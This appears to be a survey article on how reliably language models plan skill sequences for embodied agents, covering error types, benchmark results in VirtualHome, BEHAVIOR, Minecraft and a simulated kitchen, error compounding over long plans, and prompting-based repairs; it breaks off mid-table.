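# How reliable language models are as planners for embodied agents, and how skill graphs and search constrain their mistakes

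## Planners, skills and what makes a plan executable

An embodied agent is a computer system that acts through a body, such as a robot arm, a household robot on wheels or a character in a video game. To complete a long task, such as cooking a meal or making an iron tool from raw materials, it must decide which steps to take, in what order, and how to move to carry out each one. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models to choose and order the steps, because these models learn a good deal about how people do things from their training text. The resulting plans usually read well, but they also leave out needed steps, get quantities wrong and name things that don't exist. A single mistake like this can spoil a task of fifty steps. Researchers have tried to limit these mistakes by recording in advance what each step depends on, by searching for plans or checking them against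 explicit rules, and by storing steps that worked before.

### Planner and controller

*Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides embodied agents into two kinds. An end-to-end agent uses one model to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A hierarchical agent splits the work between a planner, which decides which skills to use and in what order, and a controller, which carries out one skill at a time by producing movements or key presses.

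The main reason to separate the planner from the controller is speed. An agent's body needs a new command many times a second, and a large model that reasons in text can't keep up. Small controllers trained by trial and error are fast enough, but they are hard to steer with open-ended requests. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The planner is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), which maps what the agent observes to a short written instruction. The controller maps the observation and the instruction to low-level actions, and signals when it has finished so that the planner can send the next instruction.

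The language model and the controller together beat either one alone in all seven games and simulated environments tested. In Crafter, a small survival game, the 2024 model GPT-4o scored 8.7 when it had to produce the low-level actions itself, the controller without instructions scored 12.6, and the two together scored 14.1. In MindCraft, a set of cooperative Minecraft tasks, GPT-4o alone scored 50.2, the controller alone 40.0, and the two together 70.2. Which half contributes more therefore depends on the task, and we can't tell from a whole agent's low score which half is at fault.

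Many recent robot models still separate planning from execution, even when they look like a single system. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a growing group of models in which a vision-language planner first sketches a trajectory or lists waypoints, and an execution stage then converts them into continuous motion. These plans are geometric, unlike the plans discussed below, which are lists of named skills.

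A skill is a reusable behaviour with a short goal, such as "find a cow" or "craft a stick". *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a Minecraft agent from three types: skills that find something, skills that manipulate it (killing an animal, mining a block, putting a block down) and skills that craft one item from others. The skills are kept small to make them easier to learn. When the agent was trained on five skills by trial and error, its success rate on each was higher if the target started nearby, and on one it rose from 0% to 44%. Milking a cow is therefore easier to learn as two skills, one that finds the cow and one that milks it.

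Tang and colleagues relate their split to an older idea from reinforcement learning, the options framework of Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999). An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy for acting while it runs, and a condition for stopping. A planner can ignore the policy but not the other two parts, because it needs to know each skill's preconditions (what must hold before the skill can start) and effects (what using it changes). Chains of skills have the same requirement in the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), where the state in which one skill ends has to satisfy the preconditions of the next. A list of subgoals can fail to meet this requirement even if each subgoal is sensible on its own.

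### Applicable, executable, valid

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition from classical planning. A planning task is a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where

- S is the set of states, each of which describes everything relevant about the situation, such as what the agent carries and what stands nearby;
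- A is the set of actions, with the particular objects filled in;
- γ is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state;
- s₀ is the start state;
- G is the set of goal states, a subset of S that doesn't contain s₀.

The function γ is partial, meaning it is undefined for some state-action pairs. An action a is applicable in a state s exactly when γ(s, a) is defined. Preconditions determine where γ has a value, and effects determine what that value is.

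A plan is a finite sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩. It is executable if each action a_t is applicable in the state s_{t−1} that the earlier actions produced, where s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). It is valid if it is executable and its last state s_T is in G. A task is solvable if it has a valid plan.

Each step has to fit the state that the previous steps leave behind, so an omission at step 2 may cause no visible problem until step 9. The definition also assumes that an applicable action always works and always has the same result. Real skills can fail or have varying results, so a plan can fail in ways that no inspection of it could reveal.

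The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard formal language for describing such tasks. A domain file defines the actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file defines the objects, the start state and the goal.

When a task is in this form, a short program can check a plan. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) requires that every line parse as an action on specific objects, that every action's preconditions hold when it is applied, and that the goal hold at the end. A plan that fails any of these checks gets no credit.

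### Cooking beef

Suppose a Minecraft character stands on a plain with a furnace and a sword in its inventory, and the goal is to have cooked beef. Under the rules Yuan and colleagues use, cooking consumes one piece of beef and one wooden plank, which serves as fuel. It also requires a nearby furnace, which it doesn't use up.

A plan can sound plausible without being executable. One example is to find a cow, kill it for beef, place the furnace and cook the beef. The first three steps are applicable in turn, but the fourth isn't, because the character has no fuel.

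Dropping the last step makes the plan executable, since every remaining skill can be used when its turn comes. But the character ends up beside a cold furnace with raw beef, so the plan isn't valid. Executability alone is a weak merit, because even an empty plan is executable.

A valid plan has to fetch the fuel:

| Step | Must hold before | Holds after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a cow | nothing | a cow is nearby |
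| 2. Harvest beef | a cow is nearby | 1 beef; the cow is gone |
| 3. Find a tree | nothing | a tree is nearby |
| 4. Harvest a log | a tree is nearby | 1 log |
| 5. Craft planks | 1 log | 4 planks; the log is gone |
| 6. Place the furnace | 1 furnace in the inventory | a furnace is nearby |
| 7. Cook the beef | 1 beef, 1 plank, a furnace nearby | 1 cooked beef; 3 planks left |

Whether a plan is valid depends on the written rules, which can differ from the game's. Minecraft also accepts coal as fuel, so a plan that burned coal would work in the game but fail a check against these rules. If the rules allow something the game doesn't, a plan can pass the check and fail in the game.

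A valid plan may still fail to produce cooked beef. Yuan and colleagues also count seven steps for this task, and they ran their agent on it in 30 test episodes. When the agent planned once at the start and gave up as soon as a skill failed, it succeeded in one episode (3%). When it made a new plan from the current state after each skill (replanning), it succeeded in 20%. The plans followed the rules, but the skills were unreliable. Across all the test tasks, placing a block worked 77% of the time, while the skills for gathering materials from animals, trees and rock worked between 16% and 71% of the time. If two gathering skills each work 30% of the time, placing the furnace works 77% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three succeed in about 7% of attempts, and failures to find a cow would lower that rate further.

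Much of the later evidence relies on the distinction between planning mistakes and execution failures. A planning mistake is a fault in the plan that would remain even if every skill worked perfectly. An execution failure happens when the planner chooses the right skill but the controller fails to carry it out. A perfect controller would still be stuck without fuel at the end of the four-step plan, but it would cook the beef with the seven-step one. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when the agent wrongly believes that a cow is nearby and plans correctly from that belief, but most failures are clearly one kind or the other.

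Success rates for whole tasks mix the two. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues add that these rates also don't distinguish between different planning mistakes. A run may fail because it violated one precondition or because it never came near the goal, and another may reach the goal after a step the rules forbid.

### Language models as planners

Before language models, researchers usually got a plan in one of two ways. One was to write the rules by hand in a language such as PDDL and run a search program on them. The other was to train a model on human examples from the environment, often with step-by-step instructions as input. Both methods require a lot of human work for each new environment. Language models seemed to offer a way to avoid that work, because their training text already contains many descriptions of everyday tasks such as making breakfast.

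Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested the idea in VirtualHome, a simulated household in which an activity is a short program made from 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open". They gave a model one worked example and the name of a new task, and asked it for the steps. The model received no extra training and no view of the house. Across 88 tasks in seven simulated homes, they measured executability, the share of plans that the simulator could parse and run without breaking a precondition. They also measured correctness by having ten people judge whether the steps would complete the task.

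| Source of the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |
| Codex, after translation | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3, after translation | 73.1% | 66.1% |

Judges preferred plans written by GPT-3, the largest model, to plans written by people, but the simulator could run fewer than one in twelve of GPT-3's plans. The small GPT-2 model scored higher on executability only because it often repeated the worked example regardless of the task.

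To produce the translated plans, a second language model replaced each phrase the planner wrote with the closest of the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows. The replacement was added to the prompt before the planner wrote its next step. The prompt also began with the most similar known task instead of a fixed example. Executability rose a great deal, but correctness fell by 10 to 12 points, partly because the second model handled compound instructions badly and partly because some plans now stopped too early.

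Many of GPT-3's failures were matters of wording, so the 7.8% doesn't measure how poorly it understood what depends on what. The simulator has no action called "microwave", and it uses "switch on TV" where a model may write "open TV". Removing only the phrase replacement from Huang and colleagues' three-part procedure cut GPT-3's executability from 73% to 36%, so vocabulary accounts for a large share of the failures. About a quarter of plans still failed after translation, and these are better evidence of planning mistakes because every step in them was one that VirtualHome allows. None of these are execution failures, because the study assumed a controller that could carry out steps like "grab cup".

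Google's SayCan applied language-model planning to a real robot in the same year, combining it with estimates of which skills were likely to work. The models in Huang and colleagues' study are now several generations old, and their scores are only of historical interest. Researchers still routinely measure the gap between how often people approve a model's plans and how often those plans can be executed.

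### The testbeds

VirtualHome is still in use, now with formal goals in place of human judges. *NeSyPr* (2025) uses a version from the Embodied Agent Interface benchmark, with a PDDL domain file and 338 tasks. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses the same benchmark and reports executable and valid plans separately. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote plans that ran to the end in 37.4% of tasks and reached the goal in 32.5%. *ReCAPA* (2026) reports a goal success rate of 73.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2025.

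BEHAVIOR is a collection of household activities in a more realistic simulator. Its current version, BEHAVIOR-1K, has 1,000 activities, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) cites the leaderboard of a challenge held on it this year. *ReCAPA* reports that in the BEHAVIOR part of the Embodied Agent Interface, Claude 4 Sonnet's plans ran to the end in 75% of tasks and reached the goal in 68%. For both models, many more plans failed partway than ran to the end without reaching the goal.

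ALFWorld presents household tasks as a text game matched to a simulated house. It has six task types, such as heating an object or putting two objects in one place. *ReCAPA* lists four systems that complete 95% or more of ALFWorld's tasks, so the benchmark no longer separates good planners from very good ones.

Minecraft's crafting chains create the longest dependencies. Logs become planks, planks become sticks and a crafting table, these make a wooden pickaxe, and the player needs a pickaxe to mine the stone for a better one. Yuan and colleagues' agent starts with bare hands and needs 16 different skills and an initial plan of 117 steps to make an iron pickaxe. If a planner had an independent 99% chance of getting each of those steps right, it would write a faultless plan on about 31% of attempts.

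## The mistakes language models make in skill sequences

A planner that gets 99% of its steps right can still make several kinds of mistakes, which differ in how soon someone notices them and whether the agent can repair the damage. A Minecraft agent that is missing a plank has to stop when its plan reaches the furnace. But a kitchen robot can prepare a salad on a cutting board that last held raw chicken, then serve it without any step failing.

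### Eight kinds of mistake

| Mistake | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The plan leaves out a step that a later one depends on | Taking a cup from a closed cupboard without opening it |
| Wrong order | The plan has the right steps, but one comes before the step that makes it possible | Cooking the beef and then placing the furnace |
| Wrong quantity | The plan collects or makes the wrong amount of something | Mining two cobblestones for a stone pickaxe, which takes three |
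| Invented object or skill | A step names something that doesn't exist in the environment | Loading a dishwasher in a kitchen that has none |
| Wrong action for an object | The action and the object both exist but never go together | Chopping a liquid |
| Lost track of state | A step relies on a situation that an earlier step has changed | Pouring from a jug that the plan has already emptied |
| Needless step | The plan would work without the step | Fetching a second knife that nobody uses |
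| Impossible goal | The plan pursues a goal that no sequence of steps can reach | Planning a load of laundry in a house with no washing machine |

These kinds of mistakes correspond fairly well to parts of the formal definition of a planning task. An invented object or skill produces a step that isn't in the action set A. A wrong action for an object produces a step for which the transition function γ has no value in any state the agent could reach. A missing step, a wrong order, a shortage or a lost track of state leads to a step that could work in another state, but for which γ has no value in the agent's current state. A needless step can be deleted without making the plan invalid. If the goal is impossible, no valid plan exists and the right answer is to decline.

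Researchers classify the same fault differently because several edits can often repair the same plan. Suppose a robot that can hold one thing at a time picks up a bowl and then reaches for an egg. Adding "put down the bowl" fixes the plan, so the fault looks like a missing step. Moving the egg step earlier may also fix it, so the fault could be classed as a wrong order. A researcher could equally say that the planner failed to track what the robot was holding.

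*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies errors by what is wrong with the list of steps. Its main classes are missing steps, additional steps, wrong order, hallucinated names and affordance errors (a wrong action for an object). *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which tests plans in a simulated kitchen, classifies errors by their presumed cause. Its class for failures to respect the limits of the robot's body includes the errors with the bowl and the egg. It also includes slicing a lemon without first picking up the knife, which is a missing step under the definition in *Embodied Agent Interface*. Opening a fridge that is already open is an additional step in *Embodied Agent Interface* and a state-tracking error in *SIMMER*.

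Two further schemes are coarser. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups wrong order and missing prerequisites as "logic errors". It tests software agents that call tools, so it applies to embodied planning only by analogy. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, sorts failures by how general they are. Some stem from the way language models are built and trained, some are confined to one domain, and some appear or disappear with small changes in wording. For embodied planning, it identifies affordance errors and plans that loop.

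Rates of missing steps are therefore not comparable across studies. None of these schemes has a class for wrong quantities, so the studies give no error rate for them, although quantities matter most in crafting tasks. Li and colleagues describe states with yes-or-no features, which can record that there is a log but not that there are three. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of objects that models invent, leaves errors about counts to future work.

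### How often they occur

Li and colleagues tested 18 models on household tasks from VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. They asked the models for two kinds of plan, a list of actions and a list of subgoals, which are states to reach along the way, such as "the cloth is soaked". For the subgoal plans, a search program filled in the actions between subgoals. The table shows the results on 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, which take 14.6 steps on average.

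| | GPT-4o, actions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, actions | o1-preview, actions | o1-preview, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 36% | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Wrong order | 9% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Wrong action for an object | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Needless step | 0% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Invented name | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Plan ran to the end | 53% | 69% | 91% | 62% |

These models date from 2024, so the pattern of their errors is more interesting than the percentages, which are out of date. Missing steps far outnumbered every other type of error, except in the action lists of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. That model still left out steps in a quarter of its subgoal plans, which describe the same tasks more abstractly, so its skill at listing actions didn't carry over. Li and colleagues trace many omissions to the way people write. People write "put the turkey on the table" without mentioning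 the plate, and a model trained on such sentences leaves it out too.

Needless steps were common in VirtualHome but did less harm. About 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's subgoal plans there contained one, but 92% of its plans ran to the end, so at least two thirds of the plans with a needless step were executable. The harm from such a step depends on the environment. In Minecraft, crafting a second pickaxe uses up material that a later step may need. In the kitchen that Lu and colleagues built, the action "open" requires a closed object, so opening the fridge twice counts as a failure.

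Models rarely invented objects in the table's tasks, where the instruction matched the room. Chakraborty and colleagues created mismatches in prompts from the same benchmark by adding an object to the instruction that wasn't in the scene, removing a needed object from the scene, renaming objects with synonyms, or replacing the whole scene with an unrelated one. They tested 12 models in two simulators on 2,574 of these prompts and measured the share of objects in each answer that didn't exist in the scene.

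Chakraborty and colleagues report hallucination rates up to 40 times the base rate. In VirtualHome, for example, GPT-4o invented 1.0% of its objects on the original prompts and 36.8% in unrelated scenes. The ratio is so large because the base rate is close to zero. The models also differed a good deal. In unrelated VirtualHome scenes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 14.4% of its objects and Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.0%, and neither invented any in unrelated BEHAVIOR scenes. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model they ran both with and without its thinking mode. It invented 18.4% of its objects in unrelated VirtualHome scenes without thinking and 36.0% with it.

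Some of what the study counts as hallucination is fairly harmless. A model was counted as inventing an object if it wrote "bucket" where the scene had "pail", or if it was told not to bump into a nonexistent printer and listed "not touching the printer" among its goals. The models were also writing goals for a planner, so the study shows invented objects entering one stage before the plan. The clearest evidence comes from the scenes unrelated to the task, where every object the task needs is missing and the right answer is an empty list. Even there, feedback that named the invented objects helped only partly, with the hallucination rate of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, falling from 52.6% to 38.2% after it revised its answers.

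Even when a model invents nothing, it can fail to recognise an impossible goal and replace it with one that a robot could carry out. One model in the study was told to turn on a washing machine in a scene with only a bathroom and a shower, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. Another was told to wax the dust off a vehicle that wasn't there, and it set out to dust the bed and the door.

Sun and colleagues measured how often models refuse impossible tasks, using 100 tasks of each of four types. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints and 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19% of these tasks, respectively, and 16% of those from which the researchers had removed a required tool. Models seem to catch stated contradictions much more easily than missing information or tools, which fits the household results. However, a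 language model graded the responses, and none of the tasks involved an embodied agent.

### The kitchen study

Lu and colleagues published the most detailed recent figures in June 2026. Their simulated kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, and their 100 recipes take about 27 actions each. The prompt lists every action's preconditions and effects and includes the rule that the robot can hold only one object at a time. A program then runs the model's plan line by line and tracks the state of every object.

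The program looks for two kinds of failure. An immediate failure is a step whose preconditions don't hold. A latent failure, a term Lu and colleagues borrow from safety engineering, breaks no precondition and produces no error message, but leaves something wrong at the end, such as an oven still on or a cake without baking powder. A plan with only latent failures is executable but invalid, if the goal includes safe food and a safe kitchen. Lu and colleagues also mark a latent failure as irreversible if no later action can fix it.

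| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 52% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 46% | 34% |

Each figure is the share of plans with at least one such failure, so the best model wrote a faultless plan for 17 out of 100 recipes. Most immediate failures came from ignoring the limits of the robot's body, typically by grabbing something with a full hand, even though the prompt included a rule against this. Invented objects accounted for a small share of these failures. The largest group of latent failures involved contamination spreading by contact from raw meat to a board and then to vegetables. Others came from skipping precautions that recipes rarely mention,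 or not switching things off once the dish was ready.

A careful user of the same models would probably see better figures than these. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort and switched thinking off for Llama and Qwen. The basic prompt also doesn't mention food hygiene or appliances, so some latent failures only break graders' standards that the model wasn't given, such as washing eggs before cracking them. According to the published pseudocode, the program applies a step's effects even when its preconditions have failed, so some latent failures occur in plans that a real robot would have had to abandon much earlier.

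A second prompt told the model to predict each step's effects and check a list of hazards before writing the step down. GPT-5.4's share of faultless plans rose from 13% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 11% to 52%. Both models also had more reasoning available in this condition, so the gains can't all be attributed to the prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 is a fairer comparison because its settings stayed the same, and its share rose from 1% to 26%. The prompt evidently helps, though part of its effect comes from telling the model the standards used to judge its plans.

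When Lu and colleagues split that prompt in two, each half reduced a different kind of failure. Asking GPT-5.4 only to track the state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures, such as putting the bread on the wrong board, stayed at about 1.1. Asking only for the hazard checks halved the latent failures and barely changed the immediate ones.

### What "uncontrolled" means

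The idea of uncontrollable mistakes goes back to Yuan and colleagues, who built the Minecraft agent Plan4MC. They wrote in 2023 that language models produce reasonable skill sequences but that "fixing their uncontrollable mistakes requires careful prompt engineering". They didn't define "uncontrollable mistakes". To avoid what they also call "uncontrollable failures caused by the LLM", they consult the language model only before a task begins and plan with a search program.

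An uncontrolled mistake here means a planning mistake that nothing in the system prevents or limits, so people discover it only when they check the plan or the plan fails. Restricting a planner to the objects in the room prevents it from inventing a dishwasher. Replanning after every step limits the damage from mistakes, because the agent can replace a bad choice for step 30 before it gets there. Neither measure improves the language model. "Uncontrolled" is more accurate than "uncontrollable" because Yuan and colleagues proposed a way to control these mistakes.

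How often a planner makes a mistake is separate from whether that mistake is controlled. A planner might break preconditions in a third of its plans, but if a checker rejects all of those plans before the robot moves, the mistakes only waste computing time. A mistake that occurs once in a thousand plans is still uncontrolled if nothing stops it before the robot acts.

Feedback from the environment controls only the mistakes that the environment reports, as one experiment in the kitchen shows. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with ReAct, a method in which the model reasons briefly, takes one action and reads the result before choosing the next. The simulator reported every broken precondition as soon as it occurred, and immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan. But latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and only 10% of plans were faultless, compared with 13% when the model wrote the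 whole plan without feedback. The researchers attribute the increase in latent failures to the extra actions taken during recovery, which gave contamination more chances to spread without any warning from the simulator.

### How mistakes add up over a long plan

If each step of a plan is right with probability p, independently of the others, an n-step plan is entirely right with probability pⁿ. The 40 tasks in Yuan and colleagues' test need 25 planning steps on average and 121 at most. With p = 0.99, a 25-step plan is right 78% of the time and a 121-step plan 30% of the time. To get the longest plan right 90% of the time, a planner could make only about one mistake in 1,150 steps.

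Longer plans go wrong more often. All 12 models tested by Sun and colleagues became less accurate as they predicted one, two and then three actions ahead. In Li and colleagues' results, plans for BEHAVIOR ran to the end less often than the shorter plans for VirtualHome, although the two simulators differ in other ways too. These findings show the direction of the effect but don't test the formula. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliability changes with length.

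The formula's premises are doubtful, starting with independence. A language model that gets a recipe wrong tends to get it wrong every time. Suppose a planner relies on 100 recipes, one of which is false, and a typical plan uses 25 of them. A quarter of its plans will fail, which is close to the 22% that independent slips would cause. But with independent slips, three attempts would include at least one correct plan 99% of the time, though someone would still have to identify it. With a false recipe, every plan that uses it fails on all three attempts, so retrying never raises the success rate above 75%.

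The kitchen results also suggest that failures cluster in certain plans. GPT-5.4 averaged 2.86 failures per plan. If these had been spread randomly across plans, about 6% of plans (e^−2.86) would have had none, but 13% had none. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 2.5%, but the actual figure was 11%. Some of this clustering must come from the recipes, since long ones offer more opportunities for failure than short ones. Some probably comes from single mistakes that are counted several times, as when a robot never picks up the knife and so fails at every cut.

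Repeated skills also make the formula less accurate, and the 117-step plan for an iron pickaxe uses only 16 different skills. If mistakes come mainly from not knowing what a skill requires, the chance of a faultless plan is closer to 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, than to 0.99¹¹⁷, or 31%. Other mistakes, such as losing count of the logs, do become more likely as the number of steps grows. The right exponent is probably between the number of different skills and the number of steps, and it depends on the kind of mistake.

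### Mistakes an agent can undo

The formula also treats a single wrong step as the end of the task, but an agent that can act again may still be able to reach the goal. A mistake is recoverable if some sequence of actions leads from the resulting state to the goal, and irrecoverable if none does. For example, an agent that leaves baking powder out of a cake batter can still add it before the cake goes into the oven, but not afterward.

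Whether a mistake is irreversible depends on the available supplies as much as on the mistake itself. Contaminating the lettuce ruins the salad if there is no other lettuce in the house. Lu and colleagues give contamination as their main example of an irreversible failure, but their own program doesn't count it as a failure if the food is cooked afterwards, so it is irreversible for a salad but not for a stew. In Minecraft, wasting supplies is mostly reversible, because an agent that wastes its planks can usually find another tree.

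Long tasks are much more likely to succeed if the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose that a planner still gets one step in a hundred wrong, that the agent notices every mistake at once, and that four out of five mistakes can be fixed with one extra attempt. A 121-step task then succeeds about 78% of the time, compared with 30% without recovery. If every mistake were recoverable, the agent would always finish, with only one or two extra steps on average. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that the agent notices every mistake at once. A latent failure may be easy to fix at step 5 but impossible to fix by step 20, and the agent gets no sign of it in between.

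Sun and colleagues compared whole plans written in advance with next steps chosen after seeing the results so far. GPT-4o got 19.5% of whole plans and 57.6% of next steps correct, while GPT-5 got 74.5% and 77.4%. A whole plan has more places to go wrong than a single step, so feedback doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's improvement. The small difference for GPT-5 suggests that stronger models depend less on working one step at a time, at least in tasks with software tools.

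### Judging one step and judging the whole space

To avoid an irrecoverable mistake, a planner has to know whether its next step is applicable and whether the goal can still be reached afterwards. TheQuestion of reachability depends on every sequence of actions that might follow. Recognising an impossible goal takes the same kind of knowledge. A study from July 2026 suggests that judging whether a goal can be reached is a separate ability from judging single steps, and that it improves much less as models get larger.

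The study is *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the 2022 VirtualHome experiments. It uses 1,040 questions of eight types about formal planning tasks. Some are about a single transition, such as which actions are applicable now or what state an action leads to. Others are about the whole state space, such as which facts could ever become true, or which facts must hold at some point in every valid plan (called landmarks). The researchers tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly and after step-by-step reasoning, and most also answered with files for keeping notes on a search.

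To find out how many abilities lay behind the scores, they used item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, every model has an ability θ and every question a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Their preferred version has two abilities and two difficulties:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

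Because the two factors multiply, a model that is weak in one ability can't make up for it with the other. This version explained the answers better than a single ability or two abilities added together, by the usual criteria, which penalise extra parameters. The improvement in predicting unseen answers was modest, from 84.7% to 86.1%, so the stronger evidence for two abilities is how differently they behave.

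Models were better at handling single transitions and checking finished plans when they were larger or reasoned step by step. Their ability to reason about reachability and landmarks stayed roughly the same in both cases. On open-ended questions about which actions could ever become applicable, the models answered correctly 3% of the time. On a yes-or-no version of these questions, they reached 63% with step-by-step reasoning, but guessing would have given them about half.

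Huang and colleagues then tested where the second ability breaks down, and found that Qwen3.5-27B was much better at using a list of reachable states than at producing one. When they gave it a complete and correct list, its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 57% to 70%. When they had it write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly or searched it badly. Across all question types, the programs produced a correct list for 325 questions, and the final answer was right for all of them.

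If the same division holds in embodied tasks, missing steps, misordered steps and losing track of state should become rarer with scale and reasoning, because they are mostly failures to judge a transition. They did become rarer between GPT-4o and o1-preview on BEHAVIOR. Impossible goals and irrecoverable choices should persist for longer. This is an extrapolation from fairly small models answering questions about formal puzzles. Huang and colleagues didn't test proprietary models such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and they allow that larger models may reason about the state space in ways the tested models did not.

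## Prompting as a repair, and why it is fragile

The easiest way to reduce planning mistakes is to change the prompt, which requires no training or search program. Researchers have added worked examples, rules, requests for step-by-step reasoning, reports of failed steps and criticism from a second model, and each has raised success rates in some experiments. But the gains depend on the model, the task and the wording, so a prompt that works in testing may fail on the next task. Yuan and colleagues were referring to this problem when they wrote of "careful prompt engineering", and they used a prompted planner as a baseline for Plan4MC.

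### Examples, rules and reasoning

A worked example shows the model what format to use and how the steps of a plan depend on each other. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent, DEPS, whose prompt contains such examples, written as short programs. In the plan for a wooden axe, the agent mines 3 logs and crafts them into 12 planks. It then makes 4 sticks from 2 planks, a crafting table from 4 planks, and the axe from 3 planks and 2 sticks. The lines list the materials and tools the steps need, so a model that copies the format has to write down preconditions as it plans.

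A prompt can also include rules. *BAR* (2025), a paper on another Minecraft agent, describes a version of DEPS that runs on GPT-4 and receives a recipe with each goal, such as the rule that mining stone requires at least a wooden pickaxe. This recipe should stop the model from planning to dig stone by hand, but it doesn't cover how to make the pickaxe, which the model has to get from the worked example or its training. Adding a recipe for every intermediate item would turn the prompt into a dependency graph written in words.

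Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step before it writes the plan, so it can work out details such as how many planks are left or whether the robot's hand is free. The Plan-and-Solve variant has the model list subgoals first, and the Step-Back variant has it first state the constraints that every plan must respect. Models trained for long reasoning now do much of this without a special prompt.

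ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, spreads the reasoning over the whole task by having the model write short thoughts between actions. The prompt includes worked examples in the same format, with thoughts such as "now I have found the spray bottle, next I need to take it".

### Feedback after a failed step

A prompt written before the task can't include what happens during it. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) added text to the prompt after each skill, stating whether the skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. They tested this on a kitchen robot that ran SayCan. Over 120 trials, SayCan alone completed 30.8% of its tasks. Reports of success or failure raised this to 48.7%, and lists of visible objects, which people supplied, raised it to 60.4%.

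Much of that gain came from recovering from execution failures. In some trials, the researchers interfered so that skills would fail. SayCan then completed none of the tasks with drawers and none of those that combined moving around with handling objects. With both kinds of feedback, the robot completed 44% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the combined tasks. Without interference, the gains were smaller, between 17 and 25 percentage points. When a grasp is reported as failed, the planner can order it again, which requires no better knowledge of preconditions. The feedback can also be wrong. If the success detector reports a failed skill as successful, the planner continues as if the skill had worked.

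A language model usually needs more than a report of failure to correct a planning mistake, so Wang and colleagues designed DEPS to give it more detail. When a step fails in Minecraft, a program turns the game's data on the inventory and surroundings into a short description. The language model then explains the failure, for example that the step needs three planks and the agent has fewer, and writes a new plan. The description and explanation stay in the prompt for later attempts. On 71 Minecraft tasks, DEPS nearly doubled the success rate of earlier language-model planners that used the same controller. The improvement isn't due to prompting alone, because DEPS also has a trained component that picks the quickest of several possible next steps. The explanations also depend on what the model already knows. If it doesn't know that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, it can't learn this from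 a description of the agent's inventory.

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing fact directly. A program checks each proposed step against written preconditions. If one doesn't hold, the program adds an error message to the prompt and the model proposes a correction. An earlier paper by the same group, *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting* (2022), gives the example of putting away groceries. In the model's first plan, the agent walks to the kitchen, opens the fridge and puts the groceries in, but it isn't holding any. After the message "I don't have the food", the model adds steps to walk to the groceries and grab them. It then tries to put them in a "folder", receives another error, and puts them in the pantry. The corrected plan leaves the fridge open, which produces no error message because it violates no precondition.

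The CAPE study used models from the GPT-3 family to compare messages with different amounts of detail. It covered 100 household tasks in VirtualHome and six tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. People judged whether the plans would complete the tasks.

| Feedback after a failed step | VirtualHome, executable | VirtualHome, judged correct | Spot, executable | Spot, judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
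| None | 72.5% | 38.2% | 41.6% | 16.7% |
| No message; the system tries the model's next choice | 76.4% | 38.9% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
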